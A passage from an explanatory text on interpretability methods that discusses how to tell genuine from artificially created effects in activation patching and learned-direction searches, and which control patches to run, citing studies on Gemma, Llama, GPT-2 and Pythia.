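On a task about gendered pronouns, distance to the nearest natural activation did not pick out the successful patches that needed a planted pathway. Its AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because these patches tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful ones. Grant and colleagues trained DAS with an extra penalty that keeps patched activations near natural ones, but they also warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

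Looking at the consumers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This test had an AUC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. So if little of the effect disappears, that is only partial evidence that the patch did not create it.

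It is uncertain how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task with a version of DAS that had to avoid the main directions of variation. That version is designed to find unusual routes, so the figure isn't an estimate for normal use.

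### Control patches

Patching in an activation from an unrelated prompt tests whether the activation's content matters. This control is most useful for denoising, where unrelated content shouldn't restore the right answer. It is weaker for noising, because any activation that lacks the relevant information may stop the model from giving the right answer. In that case, it helps to check whether the original patch makes the model give the answer to the prompt it came from.

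Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used related controls. Gemma 2-2B had to complete three-token patterns under one of two rules: the last token repeats the first, or it repeats the second. Without examples, the model repeated the first token 1% of the time. Copying in the outputs of 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 56%, while copying in the outputs of randomly chosen other heads gave a rate below 1%. The model's answer to the same unfinished pattern also depended on which rule the ten examples followed.

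Another control kept the rule but changed all the tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching the heads that carry the rule then gave 36% accuracy, compared with 39% when the prompts shared tokens. The patch therefore did more than copy a particular answer token.

A random direction tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. But patching along a random direction makes a much smaller change than the original patch, because the direction overlaps very little with the difference between the two activations. A better control adds a random vector with the same length as the original change. Wessel did this for a vector that raised Gemma's accuracy from 1% to 86%, and random vectors of the same length gave 0.5%.

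This control doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, because a random vector is unlikely to point along one. Wessel's next test, which addresses that better, zeroed the nine heads that normally retrieve the answer. Accuracy fell from 86% to 13%, so the added vector worked mostly through consumers that the model already uses for the task.

For a learned direction, the search also needs a control. Makelov and colleagues replaced an MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the original one. A layer with random weights can't have learned the feature, so finding an effective direction by training is, on its own, weak evidence about what a layer does.

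The most useful control for a learned direction is to patch the whole component at the same position, on the same prompts and with the same outcome measure. If patching the whole component has no effect, the direction may have opened a dormant pathway, or the component may contain two real signals that cancel. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, although they find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain cancelling signals. Either way, the component's net contribution is zero, and the effect of patching the learned direction overstates it. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting that effect as a ratio to the effect of patching the whole vector, together with the share that freezing attention removes. This takes at most five patched runs per prompt pair at each site.
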